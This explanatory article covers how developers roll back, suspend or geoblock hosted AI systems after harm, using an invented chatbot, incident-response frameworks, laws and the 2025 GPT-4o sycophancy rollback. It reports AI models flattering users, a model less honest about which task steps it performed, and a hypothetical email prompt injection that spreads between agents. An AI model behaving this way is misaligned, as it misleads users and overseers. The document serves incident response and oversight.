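# Rolling back or geoblocking a deployed AI system after local harm: how it is done and how well it contains the harm

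## What does it mean to suspend, geoblock or roll back a deployed AI system?

A company can roll back, suspend or geoblock an AI system that causes harm after its public release. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. A suspension switches off the system or one of its features, and a geoblock refuses service to people who appear to be in a particular place. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, its developer OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began to roll back the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

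Suspension, geoblocking and rollback work only on a hosted model, which runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls. Every request goes through those servers, so whoever controls them can change or refuse the answer. How well these measures contain the harm depends on which part of the service the company changes, who loses access, and how the harm spreads.

### The layers of a hosted service

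Kestrel is an invented chatbot that a small company offers to the public in Ireland and New Zealand. The company rents the underlying model from a large AI developer and has built a product around it. Users see a single text box, but at least six layers shape the answer.

The core of a deployed AI system is the model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model turns one text into another. The company inserts a system prompt, a page of standing instructions, before the user's question, and can rewrite it without retraining the model. Filters check what goes in and what comes out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that four large commercial providers offer, describes filters that use a separate model to classify text, have the main model check itself, or apply a fixed set of rules. Tools let the model do more than write,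 such as search the web or make a picture. Routing software decides which server and which version of the model handle each request. The application is the website or phone app, including its accounts, menus and default settings.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw the main distinction in this stack between the model, which is the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system, which is the model plus other components, including an interface. By that definition, Kestrel's system prompt is part of the system, not the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court that had to make the same distinction when it convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added had drawn out the behaviour.

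Engineers can change or reverse each layer separately. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three unrelated changes, none of which changed the model's weights. The company had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons (changed on 4 March, reversed on 7 April), introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session (26 March to 10 April), and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers (16 to 20 April). Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface noticed no change. Routing can also fail on its own. In August 2025, a fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. According to Anthropic's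 *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic.

Engineers can change the layers one at a time, but that does not mean they can predict the effect of each change separately. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that the components of such a service are often so intertwined that nobody can isolate one and be sure which caused a problem. Anthropic's two accounts support this. The line about shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal tests, but it did damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. In the 2025 incident, engineers removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed, which exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding. Engineers who roll back one layer therefore can't be sure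 that the other layers will still work with the older version.

### The basic terms

Suppose Kestrel's company moves to a newer version of its rented model on a Monday. By Wednesday, people in Ireland are reporting that the chatbot encourages patients to stop taking prescribed medicine. This is a local harm, meaning a harm first seen in a single region, group of users or kind of use, whether or not its cause is local. The cause may well be the new model, in which case New Zealanders are getting the same advice but have not yet reported it. Or it may be a database of health leaflets that only the Irish service uses.

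A rollback would restore last week's version of the model, the system prompt or the settings. A company that rents its model can return to an older one only if the provider still offers it, and the large providers retire old models on their own schedules. In a suspension, the company switches off Kestrel's health answers, or all of Kestrel, and puts nothing in their place, so it needs no older version.

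With a geoblock, or geofence, the company refuses requests that appear to come from Ireland. It usually judges location by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and gives a rough idea of where it is, so an Irish nurse on holiday in Auckland would still get through. Ansari's survey includes a control with a similar name, "jurisdiction-bounded inference", which mostly concerns the country where the servers do the computing. A company can process every Irish request in Ireland for data protection reasons without blocking anyone. Ansari also puts OpenAI's list of supported countries under this heading, although the list concerns where customers are, so the label alone does not show which kind of restriction a provider means.

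In a staged rollout, the company gives a new version to a small share of users or traffic, watches for problems, and then widens the share. Engineers often call the initial group a "canary". A staged rollback reduces that share in steps. Staging a release reduces exposure, which is the share of users served the faulty version multiplied by the time they are served it. If Kestrel's company had given the new model to 5% of its users for two days, the exposure would have been 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 days, compared with 2 days if everyone had received it at once.

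The share has to be measured in users, and it can be much larger than the share of requests. During Anthropic's routing fault, about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, although the fault affected only 16% of requests even in the worst hour. It also affected some users far more than others, because the system tended to send a user back to the same wrong server.

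"Staged release" is a related term that is easily confused with these. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They mainly mean widening the kind of access over time, for example by offering a model as a hosted service for a good while before publishing its weights.

### Five classes of deployment correction

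The general name for such measures comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model after release in response to danger or harm. The paper's contribution was to gather existing tools under one name and sort them into five classes. It takes much of its list from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues on safety controls, and it models its four-stage response process on cybersecurity practice.

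| Class | Examples that O'Brien and colleagues give | What it could mean for Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking individuals or groups, for instance by IP address; keeping access open for an approved list | Refuse requests from Irish addresses |
| Limits on frequency of access | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users or of applications | Allow each person twenty questions a day |
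| Limits on capabilities or features | Output filters; a shorter working memory; no further training by customers; less autonomy | Filter out answers about medicines |
| Limits on uses | A ban on high-stakes applications; a narrower model for one purpose; fewer tools | Forbid clinics to use it; cut off web search |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; powering off the servers; destroying the model; a moratorium until independent review | Take Kestrel offline |

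Geoblocking belongs in the top row, as a way of blocking a group. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's block on Italy as evidence that companies already have some of these capabilities. But a national geoblock doesn't quite fit their definition of blocking, which is a response to past or expected misuse by the people blocked. It shuts out a whole population, nearly all of whom have misused nothing and some of whom may be the people it is meant to protect.

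Rollback has no row of its own. The authors mention it under shutdown, where they note that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. They also mention it as a fallback for customers who cannot do without the service. In one example, someone has used a model to help design a pathogen, and the developer keeps the current model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation. On this view, rollback is what users still have after the developer withdraws the current version.

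Later documents tend to list rollback as a separate measure. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers returning to a previous version and ending availability as alternatives. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a return to "known-safe model checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from an earlier date) alongside revoking customers' access and restricting what agents can do. Listing rollback separately seems right to me because, unlike a shutdown, it leaves people with a working service.

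O'Brien and colleagues focus on catastrophic harm, on the scale of several million deaths. Their terms also apply to less serious harm, and they say that companies may want to shut models down for less. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with downloadable weights, for which they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

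### What is removed, and from whom

The five classes combine two decisions that a developer has to make separately: what to remove (a version, a feature, a tool or the whole service) and from whom. Limits on users settle the second question, and the other classes mostly settle the first. Everyday language also blurs the two. From "ChatGPT was banned in Italy", a reader learns who lost access but not whether ChatGPT itself changed. "OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o" describes a change without specifying which users it affected.

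These decisions are separate, so a developer can combine them freely. Kestrel's company could restore last week's model only in Ireland and keep the new one in New Zealand. It could switch off health answers in both countries, or only for users under eighteen. O'Brien and colleagues encourage such combinations, and suggest, for example, that a developer might limit a model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications.

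A measure can easily miss its target when the two decisions don't match. If the new model is at fault, blocking Ireland protects users there but leaves New Zealanders with the same bad advice. If the Irish health leaflets are at fault, a worldwide rollback takes a sound model away from New Zealand and may not help Ireland. The Italian case was partly a mismatch of this kind. The regulator objected to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the model, but the restriction applied to the service, and OpenAI restored access after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model throughout, unaffected by the remedy.

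The same company does not always make both decisions. Neumann and Singh stress that each party in the chain sees and controls only the components it manages. Kestrel's owner can edit the prompt, tighten a filter or withdraw its product from a country, but only the developer of the rented model can retrain it or keep the old version available. *AI Security Priorities* divides the work the same way: businesses that use AI disable the affected application and coordinate with their provider, and the provider repairs the model or rolls it back.

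### Four kinds of harm

How well any of this contains a harm depends also on where the harm goes after the model has produced its answer.

Some harm is confined to the user, as when a patient in Cork reads Kestrel's advice and stops taking her tablets. The harm from the GPT-4o update was largely of this kind. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as the concerns, and these fall on the person in the conversation. Of the harms that occur online, this is the kind a geoblock is most likely to contain. If it keeps Irish users out, it ends their exposure, and what happens in New Zealand makes little difference to them. The block does not help a patient who has already stopped taking her tablets.

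Other harm spreads through outputs that people can share. Suppose someone in Wellington uses Kestrel's image tool to make a fake nude picture of a student in Galway and posts it where her classmates will see it. The student never used Kestrel, so blocking the tool in Ireland would not have helped her. This is a spillover, an effect on people to whom a measure was not applied, or who suffer because it was not applied elsewhere. Withdrawing the tool everywhere would prevent more pictures like this but would not remove the one already posted. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues say that once a user has circulated a pathogen design, containment of that incident has failed, although new restrictions may still prevent others like it.

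A harm may also reproduce itself, from user to user or from agent to agent (an agent is an AI system that acts through tools with little supervision). Suppose Kestrel can read and send email, and it receives a message with a hidden instruction to forward that message to every contact. The contacts' assistants then do the same. People can also spread a harm, as when one user publishes a trick for getting round a filter and others try it and pass it on. A shared picture does damage wherever it goes, but each copy of a self-reproducing harm can also start further copies, so delay does more damage, and a few users outside the block may be enough to restart the spread. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which one running copy of a model hijacks requests meant for other copies. The developer restricts access to a short list of essential customers, but they still get strange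 answers until the system is shut down completely. The example isn't evidence of how often such incidents happen, but it shows why restricting users can fail when they aren't the source of the problem.

Finally, some harm is tied to a physical place. A driverless car, for example, can injure only people on the roads where it drives. An operator can keep it out of a city with some confidence, because nobody can disguise a car's location the way they can disguise the origin of a web request. But the harm can happen too quickly for a geofence to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example of a failure that is over almost as soon as it starts, so a geofence drawn afterwards can only prevent later crashes. A chatbot's user may also be far from the danger when they get the answer. If Kestrel recommends a cliff path in Kerry that has collapsed, the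 danger is in Ireland, but the walker may have planned the trip from Auckland, where a block on Irish addresses would not have stopped her from getting the recommendation.

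## What do incident plans and laws ask of developers?

By Wednesday in the Kestrel example, people in Ireland are reporting dangerous medical advice and nobody yet knows the cause. Someone at the company has to choose between restoring last week's model, switching off health answers and blocking access from Ireland. An incident plan is meant to settle as much of that choice as possible beforehand. Most laws apply later, when they require the developer to report what happened. Only some let an authority order a system off the market.

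### The four-stage process

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their process from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to computer security incidents. Their process has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

To prepare, the developer lists the ways its model could cause serious harm and sets a trigger and an action for each. In the paper's hypothetical case of the hijacked requests, access automatically narrows to essential customers once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where people would react too slowly, but they also want staff to be able to act manually, because nobody will foresee every kind of failure.

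The plan also has to name who decides. In the same case, the trouble starts at about one in the morning, and by five the security team has concluded that it is a hack. While the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, the team's leader consults the playbook, a prepared list of steps for one type of incident, and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The paper does not recommend how a company should divide this authority, but it describes a tradition of sharing it widely. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull the "Andon cord" to halt work, and Amazon lets customer-support staff pull a product from sale after reports of defects. Letting more people stop a system makes the company less likely to miss an emergency but more likely to stop the system unnecessarily, which can itself cause harm when an emergency service depends on the model.

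For that reason, developers and their safety-critical customers should agree on fallbacks before an incident. Besides the approved list and the earlier model described above, the customer might switch to ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to state that the developer may restrict the model in this way. They also suggest exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer does not restore a dangerous model early to avoid paying compensation.

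To monitor for the triggers, the developer can retest the released model, check inputs and outputs automatically, and follow user complaints and news reports. Analysts then separate real incidents from authorised tests and false alarms. If the thresholds are too low, false alarms pile up and staff stop treating alerts as urgent. If the response is automatic, users can also lose access to a model that is working properly. The paper proposes a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

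Execution starts once the team has confirmed a serious incident. The team alerts the authorities and industry partners, then contains the problem by limiting its spread and remediates it by removing the cause. For example, Kestrel's company could contain the harm by switching off health answers on Wednesday and later remediate it by correcting a faulty leaflet in the Irish database.

In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repaired model, preferably with outside auditors, and decides whether to restore it. It also reviews why its earlier checks missed the fault. The developer may need other people's consent to restore service. O'Brien and colleagues cite AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, which the company paused after a participant fell ill. The company needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials.

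O'Brien and colleagues propose this process and illustrate it with hypothetical examples. They have not measured whether companies that follow it contain harm sooner.

### Where the industry frameworks put rollback

Two industry bodies published more detailed frameworks in 2025, both built on NIST's life cycle. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, published the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* for security staff with no deep knowledge of AI.

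The Coalition for Secure AI recommends rollback at three points. Its summary lists a return to the prior model under containment, alongside disabling tools and closing off high-risk features. Its detailed workflow lists a return to "secure versions" under eradication, the step that removes the cause. A third list places the rollback of customised models and of agents' stored state under recovery. The timing matters because the team should know more at some points than at others. A team that rolls back to contain an incident, as Kestrel's company would on Wednesday, is guessing that the older version lacks the fault. By the eradication step, the team should have found the cause and be able to check whether the older version has it.

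In the Coalition's sample chart, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries it out. The commander consults the legal team first and informs the communications team. The framework also lists unclear authority to disable or roll back a system among the gaps to close after an incident. OWASP gives the decision to a "model governance lead", who judges whether a rollback or a kill switch is justified. In *Expect the unexpected*, Google's crisis manager Kumakaw describes a similar practice, in which a single owner sets priorities and coordinates the separate teams.

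Both frameworks describe many ways to partially restrict a system. The Coalition's measures depend on the system's design. For a chatbot with memory, the team wipes the memory and isolates sessions. For a system that looks things up in documents, it quarantines the suspect source. For an agent, it disables the tools. One sample playbook covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. If the instructions came from a user, the team suspends that user's session. If they came from a web page, it filters or removes the retrieved text. It takes an agent offline only if the instructions are in the agent's own configuration.

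The Coalition also asks teams to make forensic copies, including of the model weights, before they start containment. Doing this thoroughly leaves users exposed for longer. The Coalition warns against destroying evidence but does not specify how much delay is acceptable.

Under OWASP's guide, the response team scores an incident from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as the effect on the system's function and on data, and the highest score determines the severity. For the top severity level, the guide gives example limits of 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. If the fault came from a supplier's component, the team can retire the model, roll it back to a "known-good version", retrain it, limit its use or filter its outputs.

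OWASP's advice is less detailed for a company that rents its model. The guide's "Isolation and Rollback" steps for this situation are to revoke the access keys, suspend or limit the connection to the provider, and watch for suspicious use. None of them restores an older version, which is understandable because that choice belongs to the provider. Kestrel's company could follow every step and still be able to offer its users only a suspension or a different supplier.

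### Geography

Neither framework's containment steps include withdrawing a system from a country. The Coalition lists blocking users and IP addresses, the technical basis of a geoblock, but only as a defence against particular attackers. Regions come up in two other places: a type of incident in which a model's output is unacceptable in some regions or cultures, and a warning that reporting rules differ between jurisdictions. OWASP's instructions for measuring the "blast radius" of an incident cover models, datasets, applications, decisions, financial losses and connected AI systems, but not where the affected people live. OWASP's regional incident managers are there to give large companies round-the-clock coverage.

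An incident team at Kestrel could therefore follow either document closely without checking whether the fault was limited to Ireland or worldwide, even though the value of a geoblock depends on this.

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, rates systems on whether the operator can see what the system is doing and whether the operator can control one part without stopping the rest. An operator who has control but cannot see the cause of a problem tends to overreact, which the institute warns can lead to excessive suspension of the whole system. The same reasoning applies to regions. Unless the company logs which model version and database served each answer, it cannot show that a problem is confined to Ireland, for example, and so has no good grounds for leaving the system unchanged in New Zealand. The institute presents its scheme as a concept,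 with illustrative scenarios rather than results from operators who have tried it.

### How the plans compare with practice

OWASP's four-hour limit for removing the cause looks optimistic. Brennen (2026) notes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a "short-term containment plan" before release for handling it during those weeks. The cases in the previous section fit Brennen's account better than OWASP's timetable. OpenAI began to reverse the GPT-4o update after three days, and Anthropic took about a month to reverse the first of its three changes to Claude Code. The comparison is rough because OWASP's limits apply to incidents that a team has already declared, and some of the delay in those cases came before anyone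 had recognised the problem. OWASP also offers its limits only as examples for companies to adapt.

The two industry frameworks also focus mainly on attacks, but In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95% involved no attacker, according to Brennen. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and publicly reported cases may not be typical, so the exact share may well differ today. Still, neither the GPT-4o update nor the Claude Code changes involved an attacker. A team trained to look for stolen keys and poisoned data may be slow to see that the fault lies in its own company's latest attempt to improve the system.

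Lack of technology is probably not the main obstacle. Ansari used evidence from four vendors to rate twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model in use. Ansari found that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. The ratings measure only whether the technology exists, not how completely or reliably it restricts a model. They are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

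More importantly, Ansari concludes that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the users trying to defeat the controls have low to medium ability. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state-level operator that wants to evade it. Customers who retrain a model can also remove restrictions built into it, although controls that the platform applies from outside, such as ending an account's access, can still work. A regulator that wants a hosted model withdrawn therefore has to persuade or compel the provider, which is able to withdraw it.

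Experts seem to consider better incident plans cost-effective but less important than some other measures. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, drew on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. Systems for sharing information about incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions about AI security in general, not measurements of how much harm a playbook prevents, and some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security services.

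### What developers have promised

Large developers also publish safety policies, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting deployment. METR defines this as a commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. The comparison lists nine common elements, and withdrawing or reverting a model that is already public is not among them.

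At least one developer's policy has included a commitment very close to rollback. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the version that METR compared, Anthropic promised to withdraw a released model if the model needed stronger safeguards and no interim measure could make the risk acceptable. The company would replace it with a model below the relevant capability threshold.

Few local harms would meet that condition, though. Anthropic's policy covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that carries out AI research. OpenAI's list was nearly the same, and Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A chatbot that persuades some patients in Ireland to stop taking their tablets would probably not reach the thresholds in any of the three. All twelve policies also allow for revision,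 so developers may drop a promise in a later version.

Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make a broader promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its "systemic risks" are no longer acceptable. The code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, and systemic risks are again large-scale ones.

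### Duties to report and powers to withdraw

California makes some of these promises legally binding. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework and "implement" and "comply with" it, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The framework must explain how the developer will respond to critical safety incidents, but the law does not prescribe rollback or any other response. A developer that firmly promises in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model must do so while the promise stands, but it can limit its obligations by publishing a vaguer plan. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

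The law separately requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Kestrel's bad advice would almost certainly not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

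Neither reporting duty requires a developer to restrict the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came close to such a rule. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. Ansari notes that the Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Grave harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, so the developer of Kestrel's underlying model might have to report the harm Kestrel's advice did to a patient, even though California required no report.

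Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. Before making a request, it can open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. Although the measure is called a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

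| Rule | What it provides | Report or contain | Where a containment measure applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developer reports critical safety incidents within 15 days | Report | No containment measure attached |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Developer reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Report | No containment measure attached |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model reports serious incidents | Report | No containment measure attached |
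| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Contain | EU market |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules | Contain | EU market |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority can demand correction and, if that fails, ban the system | Contain | Correction: EU market. Ban: the authority's own country |

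Article 20 is the Act's most direct requirement that a company act without waiting for an order. It covers only "high-risk" systems, meaning those in listed uses such as recruitment and those in certain regulated products, and an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for them until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act distinguishes withdrawing a system, which means no longer supplying it to new customers, from recalling it, which means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. A provider that hosts its own model can do both from its servers. The Act does not list rollback separately, but a provider could presumably use it to correct a system if the older version met the rules.

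In the Act, making a model available on the market means the Union market, so a provider could satisfy a Commission order by geoblocking the EU and decide for itself whether to keep serving the model elsewhere. A national authority acting under Article 79 can require the company to correct a system throughout the EU, but if the company fails to do so, the authority's ban initially covers only its own country. The other member states are supposed to follow if nobody objects within three months.

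Authorities can also act under laws that are not specifically about AI. Italy's acted against ChatGPT under data protection law, and Britain's regulator investigated the chatbot Grok under online safety law. An Irish order against Kestrel under such a law would likewise let the company decide what to do in New Zealand, unless an authority there also acted.

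## How is a faulty model update reversed, and how quickly?

If Kestrel's company decides on Wednesday to restore last week's model, its engineers have to move users' requests from the new version back to the old one. This may take only minutes if the old version is still running on spare servers, but it took OpenAI about a day for GPT-4o. In most of the published cases, the developer took longer to recognise the fault than to reverse it. How long users are exposed therefore depends heavily on how the company released the new version and what it measured during the release.

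### Releasing a version in stages

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run online services, describes giving a new version to a small group of users first, called the canary. The users who stay on the old version serve as a control group. If the canary group does about as well as the control group, the engineers give the new version to more people and compare again. If it does clearly worse, they stop and send the canary group's requests back to the old version.

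Engineers have to look at the results from the new and old versions separately. Google gives the example of a new version that receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. The failure rate for the whole service is then only 1%, which staff could mistake for ordinary noise. The two versions also have to run at the same time. If a company moves everyone to the new version on a Friday, it can only compare Saturday's results with Thursday's, and people may use the service differently at weekends.

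*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes two checks before the canary. Engineers first run the new version offline on a fixed set of prompts. Then they send it "shadow traffic", which consists of copies of live requests, and record its answers without showing them to anyone. Shadow traffic exposes no users to the new version's faulty answers, but it reveals little about how a long conversation with that version would develop, because users are replying to the old one.

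Somebody must also have the power to end the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, calls for an explicit stop condition, an explicit authority to stop, and a record of how long the canary ran and how much traffic it received. It also bars the agent from changing itself during the trial. A similar rule makes sense for a chatbot, because if Kestrel's staff rewrote the system prompt halfway through the trial of a new model, they could not tell which change had caused the result.

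*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests testing a changed prompt in a canary release to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Google gives no general figure because a service with few users or very varied requests needs longer to collect a representative sample. It recommends first checking for crashes and failed requests in a small group, then enlarging the group to examine measures that need more data.

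Staging delays good updates as well as bad ones. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* on 13 data streams, using prediction models rather than chatbots. Such models get worse as the world changes, so operators have to keep retraining them. Their system put each retrained model through a two-stage canary and could roll it back. Its score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When retraining lowered the score by no more than one wrong prediction did, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. With larger retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within certain penalty ranges. The result may not carry over to Kestrel, because the scoring treats all errors as equally bad, while some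 errors in medical advice can put a patient in hospital.

### Moving users back

*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) reports that Google's engineers roll back a faulty release before investigating the cause. Hilton warns against quickly patching the new version instead, because engineers make mistakes when they write code under pressure and the patched version will have had less testing than the old one. Hilton also advises teams that have not done a rollback for a few weeks to practice on a healthy release, to make sure that a rollback will work when they need it.

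The fastest way to reverse an update is to keep two complete copies of the service, which engineers call blue/green deployment. One copy serves users while the other stands by, so a rollback only requires redirecting requests. Google notes that this takes twice the resources. For a large AI model, that means many more expensive chips, so a company may well have given the old version's servers to the new one. In that case, it has to roll back in stages, loading the old model onto a few servers at a time while the rest keep the service running.

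Other changes may also depend on the new version. Hilton gives the example of a release that changes the structure of a database. The old software was not designed for the new structure, and nobody has tested the two together. If Kestrel's new version stored its notes about each user in a new format, last week's version might be unable to read them. Hilton's solution is to first release an intermediate version, identical to the old one except that it can handle the new format. The company then changes the format, and releases the new features after that. If those features fail, it can return to the intermediate version without changing the database.

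A company that rents its model may not know there is an update to reverse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update hosted models without changing the version name, and that these updates can alter an application's behaviour or weaken its safety limits. The paper recommends that customers run their own tests, grouped by type of risk, and block any update that fails. Kestrel's company could use such tests to detect a change in its medical advice, but it could block the change only if the provider still offered the earlier version.

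### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April 2025 update and chose a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The engineers gave these candidates to some users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

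OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. After that, no ordinary ChatGPT users remained on the old version for comparison. The company spent the weekend watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. Users complained at once about the flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

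By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to reverse the update. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, but a prompt could only partly correct the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who suggested that sycophancy becomes embedded in the weights once a company trains a model to flatter. OpenAI intended the new prompt to remove much of the harm, but its account gives no figure for how much it removed.

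The rollback itself began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it moved at this pace to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free ChatGPT users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow later that day. For part of the rollback, then, only paying users still had the faulty model.

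OpenAI restored a late-March update called GG, but Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but probably not all of it.

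### Why the tests missed the flattery

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this addition, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

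The offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it mostly used its hallucination (making things up) and deception tests to track progress. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

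The A/B test was misleading in a different way, because it recorded whether users liked the answers and came back, and people often like flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Running the same test on more people would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

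OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had detected the fault before release. OpenAI admits that it gave more weight to the favourable metrics, releasing the update because users in the trial had liked it, and calls this "the wrong call".

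OpenAI then promised to treat faults in behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. In September 2026, it called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so no rollback was necessary. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said it cancelled the release because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had carried out.

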